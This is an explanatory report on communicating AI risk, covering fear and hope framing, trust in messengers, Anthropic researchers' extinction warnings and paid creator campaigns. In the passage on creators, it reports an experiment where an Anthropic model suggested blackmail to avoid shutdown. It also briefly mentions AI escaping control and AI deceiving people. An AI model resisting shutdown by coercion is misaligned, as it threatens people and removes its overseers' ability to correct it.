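The best-known theory of frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to the model, people first judge how bad a threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it. People who see a solution try to deal with the danger, while those who see none try to get rid of the fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

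Most of the research behind this is about health, where efficacy is fairly simple because a smoker, for example, can stop smoking. Someone afraid of superintelligence has to believe both that a law or treaty would work and that ordinary people can help bring it about.

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk for a master's dissertation at Oxford. About 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

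| Outcome | Result | What seemed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear raised it most, then the mixed article, then hope | Fearful feelings, partly offset because readers found the fearful article less credible |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three raised it; hope was highest, but not significantly | Belief that regulation would work, credibility, and also fear |
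| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most | Fearful feelings increased support and hopeful ones reduced it |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised it slightly | Strong feelings of either kind |

The fearful article mostly changed how many people gave extreme ratings. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the control group's. A campaigner who wants a few very worried activists might therefore choose the fearful article even if another article persuaded as many people overall.

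The results for regulation are roughly what Witte's model implies. The hopeful article frightened people less but made regulation look more effective, and these effects seem to have balanced out. Hope can undermine the case for a pause, however, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress has less reason to want them to stop. So the right tone depends on the request, and a film that ends hopefully before calling for a halt to AI development may weaken its own case.

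Roniger warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory noted in a comment that there was only one article for each emotion. The hopeful article differed in facts as well as tone, so its effects may have come from the facts about safety research. The explanations in the last column rest on mediation analysis, so they are less certain than the results.

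Studies of climate change messaging have much larger samples, but they don't settle the matter. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which 31,324 Americans each tried one of 17 short exercises, and positive approaches did best at encouraging collective action. Yet in the Facebook trial by Shreedhar and colleagues, advertisements about urgency and floods did better than polite ones. The two results can be reconciled, because an advertisement has to stop someone scrolling, while a person doing a survey exercise is already paying attention. The successful advertisements also told people what to do, so they conveyed some efficacy as well as alarm.

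*UK Compass*, a 2026 British study of AI and politics, is consistent with this. In a dial test of five policy messages, the strongest identified who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Five messages are too few to show which of these elements mattered, but a typical warning about extinction covers only what is at stake.

A single message is likely to have a small effect whatever its tone, so the choice between fear and hope may change attitudes by only about one percentage point. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten popular strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

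### Distress, fatalism and violence

People who are frightened and see no way out don't always give up, as the reactions to *The Day After* showed.

A small British study of climate change suggests that the kind of fear may matter. Beech's *Does climate change dread leave us too powerless to act?* reports that researchers at Anglia Ruskin University asked 418 people about ten emotions. Those who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, and those who felt dread were less likely to. Dread may go with a sense that the outcome is already decided. But the researchers measured how people happened to feel at the time, not how they responded to a message, so the study doesn't show that a frightening film would produce either reaction.

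If the distinction holds for AI, wording could matter a good deal. "We have three years to stop this" and "we have three years left" are about equally alarming, but only the first suggests that the listener can still do something. The line in *The AI Doc* about children who "won't see high school" is like the second.

No published experiment seems to have followed people for weeks after a warning about AI to see whether they slept badly, gave up on plans or became depressed. Researchers have asked about concern, and they usually treat an increase as a success. But a rise from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale could mean that someone has started writing to politicians or that they lie awake at night. Adding a standard anxiety questionnaire to a follow-up survey would be cheap and particularly useful for films that schools might show.

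In Social Change Lab's trial, anger reportedly predicted willingness to act, whereas anxiety did not. Campaigners who follow this evidence will be drawn to messages that provoke anger by naming a culprit, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cautions that anger can also lead to indefensible acts.

Experiments of this size can't show whether warnings about AI cause violence. If a message made one viewer in a million violent, an experiment with 10,000 participants would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a video with ten million viewers would make about ten people violent. Researchers would have to find out what actual attackers had watched and read, and would still struggle to tell whether a warning had created the motive or given an existing one a target.

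## Who is believed, and what warnings do to trust

Campaigners generally assume that audiences would respond differently to the same warning from a professor, a chief executive or a YouTuber. A warning may also change what people think of the companies that build AI and the governments that are supposed to control them. Pollsters have asked a lot about whom people trust on AI, but few experiments have varied the source of a message while keeping its content the same.

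### Whom people say they trust

The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. AI researchers at universities ranked first among those whom respondents would trust for guidance on AI safety. International bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did fairly well, but one in five respondents trusted nobody. University researchers were the most trusted, but respondents mostly got their information about AI from social media and traditional news.

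Bryson Gillette also scored people on their knowledge of what AI can already do. In the highest-scoring group, 26% trusted nobody. The lowest-scoring group trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The test included questions about whether AI can deceive people and try to avoid being shut down, so people who already followed warnings about AI had an advantage. The results therefore don't establish that learning about AI makes people stop believing the companies.

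According to the media analysis firm CARMA, chief executives make up almost half of the commentators in coverage of AI but are among the least trusted sources on it, while academics are the most trusted. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much" and 3% said they had a lot.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* covers a different kind of trust, whether Americans trust people and institutions to use AI responsibly. The table gives the share of Americans who trust each one minus the share who don't.

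| Person or institution | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Your family | +7 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Schools and universities | −3 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| News organisations | −22 |
| Federal government | −28 |

This is not a ranking of messengers, because someone might trust a hospital to use AI sensibly without wanting its opinion on extinction risk. Still, a campaigner who avoids company spokespeople because the public distrusts them may do no better with a government official. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that less than half of American adults trust information from government agencies, and that trust in federal information has fallen on a range of issues since 2024.

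The best messenger may also depend on the audience's politics. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States, but people's trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not convince conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups, but liberals found the same warnings fairly convincing.

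### A scientist or a news article

People who say they trust professors may not be persuaded by one. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of the source directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from Prolific to read one of four short texts about AI and the environment, or no text.

Two negative texts warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and two positive texts described how AI could save energy in buildings. In each pair, one text attributed the claims to scientists and the other to a recent news article, but the wording was otherwise almost identical. The table shows how much each text changed people's belief that AI is good for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100.

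| | Citing scientists | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the content mattered a great deal and the source hardly at all. (One sentence in the paper's discussion implies the opposite, apparently because a "not" is missing.) The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, whether people would prefer an AI-enabled fridge. Scientists did better on that outcome, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 28.

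Campaigners might be more interested in support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which the negative text raised by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and, judging from the combined result, by about 3 when it cited the news. The difference between the two sources was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for scientists. The researchers had planned a sample that could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, and many effects of messages on policy attitudes are smaller than that.

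The experiment also tested a rather weak version of the idea that messengers matter. Neither the scientist nor the news outlet was named, the news article was about research, and readers had no reason to suspect either source of a commercial motive. A text that quoted Sam Altman might have done worse than one that quoted a professor. However, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the choice between four kinds of messenger, who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, also made no difference.

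The Existential Risk Observatory's finding that trusted outlets raised concern more doesn't contradict this, because each outlet in its study carried a different item, which could explain the difference. Participants in all these studies also had to read what they were given, but a messenger may matter mainly for getting people to pay attention in the first place, as ControlAI found when it paid an established YouTuber.

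### Three Anthropic researchers

Company insiders are unusual messengers because they know more than almost anyone about unreleased AI systems and often own shares in the company. The clearest recent case is Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, published when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post on X, in which he insisted, "This is not a marketing stunt."

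Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% within a decade, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

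People usually discount a claim that benefits the speaker and give more weight to one that costs the speaker something. This can be written as a formula for how a listener should judge whether the speaker is sincere:

*odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if sincere ÷ chance of the warning if insincere)*

Suppose a listener starts at even odds that an employee is sincere, and thinks a sincere employee would be four times as likely as an insincere one to publish such a post. The odds become four to one, so the listener should be 80% confident that the employee means it. If the post would be just as useful to an employee who didn't believe it, both would be equally likely to publish it, and the listener should stay at even odds.

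### The marketing objection

Critics think the ratio is closer to one because warnings of extinction are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe people out. Muldowney and Bender made a similar complaint about *The AI Doc*.

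Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real but calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He doesn't accuse Coxon of lying, and his claim is mainly about the effect of the warnings, so proof that Coxon was sincere would not refute him. VandeHei and Allen report a more cynical version, in which Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger partly to get regulation that would suit them as the dominant companies.

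The September statements only partly work as a sales pitch. An investor might be impressed that Anthropic's product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but presumably less impressed that the company has no plan for controlling the next one. Coxon also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly.

The warning also came at an awkward time for Anthropic. Nolan reports that the company had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says the warning could complicate those plans. But its effect on the valuation is unknown, because nobody can tell what investors would have thought the company was worth without it.

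Coxon also wrote in his post that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear privately, the opposite of what people running a marketing campaign would be expected to do. This is one person's account, but VandeHei and Allen say that dozens of people inside the two companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. VandeHei and Allen still call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

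Some of Serazio's research counts against his conclusion. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The commercials he describes show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would probably use it in their advertising. Fear might still appeal to investors, who want to know how big the technology could become, so his conclusion seems stronger for investors than for customers.

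It also doesn't explain why people with no AI shares give similar warnings. Nolan points out that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, machine learning researchers typically put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is close to 10%. Marks's remark about senior staff doesn't support either side much, because senior staff probably own the most shares and so have the most to gain from hype and to lose from a panic.

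The three researchers very probably meant what they wrote. Their posts are therefore good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Employees see systems that outsiders don't, but they also chose to work at a company known for worrying about this danger, and they work with people who share the worry.

Chief executives' warnings deserve more suspicion, because the remedy they propose may help their companies. A few days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. A joint slowdown could make everyone safer, but it would also spare each company the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

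Actions may be more convincing than statements. CARMA found that Anthropic's long-standing messages about safety resonated only after the company clashed with the US government over export controls and military AI. The measured result was mostly a rise in visibility, which doesn't show that people believed the company. Still, the finding roughly fits the argument that warnings are more credible when the speaker has something to lose, since a dispute with the government can hurt a company's business.

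### How many people think it is a stunt

Most Americans don't seem to think AI leaders are warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, in which 26% held that view. About two thirds thought there was at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

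Landymore concludes that the public is by and large "buying" what AI leaders say, which is a stronger claim than the poll supports. Someone who doesn't think the warnings are a stunt might still think the leaders are mistaken, or have no opinion about their motives. People who fear AI may also have got that fear from other sources.

Quinnipiac University Poll's figures show that people can share a concern with leaders they distrust. In the same survey, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. The two groups must overlap considerably:

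*73% + 74% − 100% = 47%*

So at least 47% of Americans were both worried and distrustful. The warnings might have contributed to the distrust. Someone who hears a chief executive say a product could kill everyone, then sees the company keep building it, could reasonably believe the warning and trust the chief executive less.

Both polls asked about leaders, so they don't show whether people respond differently to someone who has resigned. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a current employee, a former employee or a university researcher.

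### Lower trust in AI and its makers

A warning on one subject can lower people's opinion of AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts were about electricity and emissions, but people who read them also rated AI's likely effect on humanity 10.5 points lower than the control group did, and expected to use chatbots less. The positive texts had no such effect on people's broader views, perhaps because those texts dealt only with energy in buildings.

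This effect is on opinions of AI rather than on trust in institutions. The researchers asked about trust in scientists, the news media and social media before people read anything, but they don't report asking again afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether a gloomy message makes people trust scientists less.

Polls can't show how much distrust comes from warnings either. Gallup found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, but that was also a year of AI hacks, price rises and disputes over data centres. The Seismic Foundation reported that 42% of people think AI developers do not have the public's interests in mind, while 33% think they do. That is a much closer split than Quinnipiac's, probably because the questions and countries differed.

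Trust matters to campaigners partly because it is linked to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier and people who trusted the government were more likely to support both softer measures, such as slowing development, and outright bans on some kinds of AI. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions.

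These are all correlations. Someone who dislikes big business might distrust AI companies and favour regulation for that reason, without either opinion causing the other. If the relationships were causal, though, campaigners who attack both companies and politicians would have a problem. Convincing people that companies are reckless should increase support for regulation, but convincing them that the government is incompetent or corrupt should reduce it.

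So far, Americans have wanted the government to act on AI despite their low trust in it. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, yet about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may have increased support, since it lets people support rules without imagining a politician enforcing them.

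Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024 and found that trust in science was among the main factors associated with people's feelings about AI. They had expected people with more trust in science to worry less. They measured this trust by whether people believed that science can overcome almost any problem or that it tends to replace old problems with new ones. That is closer to optimism about technology than to trust in scientists who warn about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

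Earlier research found that people who had more trust in the scientists and companies developing AI were more supportive of it. A campaign that relies on scientific authority may therefore have difficulty, because the people most inclined to respect scientists may also be the most inclined to assume that scientists have the problem under control.

### Creators paid to warn

Safety groups have begun to pay online creators because the creators already have audiences that trust them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme whose application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. It also reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, that got 1.8 million views.

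The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their output during that time to be about AI's effects on society. Fellows don't have to predict extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs with a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. These viewers might never hear about AI risk from a researcher in San Francisco.

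A sponsor can pay for a messenger's credibility without persuading the messenger. Green's channel carried the episode that ControlAI sponsored, but he said in a statement to the newspaper that, while he takes many points of view on AI seriously, he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer who trusts Green might assume that he shares his sponsor's fears, and even a clear label saying who paid would not correct that assumption.

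The pursuit of views, like money from sponsors, can distort a creator's message. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. After the video flopped, Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the title gave it more prominence than the researchers had.

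### Money from the industry

The technology industry also pays for political messages about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. These super PACs call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The best known, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments.

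That is over 80 times the Future of Life Institute's planned annual spending on creators, but a super PAC spends mostly on elections, and the institute has other campaigns. Safety donors have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, largely on research and on persuading universities and governments to take existential risk seriously. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

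Some funding connects groups that appear to be opponents. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Critics can use this to argue that warnings about AI serve one company's interests. But the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, now campaigns against Anthropic, so a donor's investments evidently don't determine what every group says. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of its safety practices, rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries that many are too close to the companies to propose solutions that would really hurt them.

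### What disclosure tells the audience

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions and shows viewers a notice, but the notice doesn't itself name the sponsor. American consumer protection rules require creators to disclose payment for endorsing a product, but it is less clear how far they cover payment for promoting a political cause. Unlike super PACs, many advocacy nonprofits don't have to disclose their donors. A viewer may therefore learn that a group with an appealing name paid for a video, but not who funds the group.

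No published experiment seems to have tested how disclosing a sponsor changes people's response to a message about AI. Research on commercial advertising generally finds that disclosure helps people recognise an attempt to persuade them and makes them somewhat less favourable to the message, though many viewers don't notice the label. Disclosure might reduce support for a safety group's message less than for an AI company's, because people may see the group as having no product to sell. But they may also assume that anyone who sponsors a video has something to sell.

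A researcher could test this by showing people the same video with no label, with a label naming a safety group as the sponsor, or with a label naming an AI company. The test could also include viewers who learn about the payment only afterwards, because a campaign that hides its sponsorship risks being found out, and its viewers might then stop trusting the creator as well as the sponsor.
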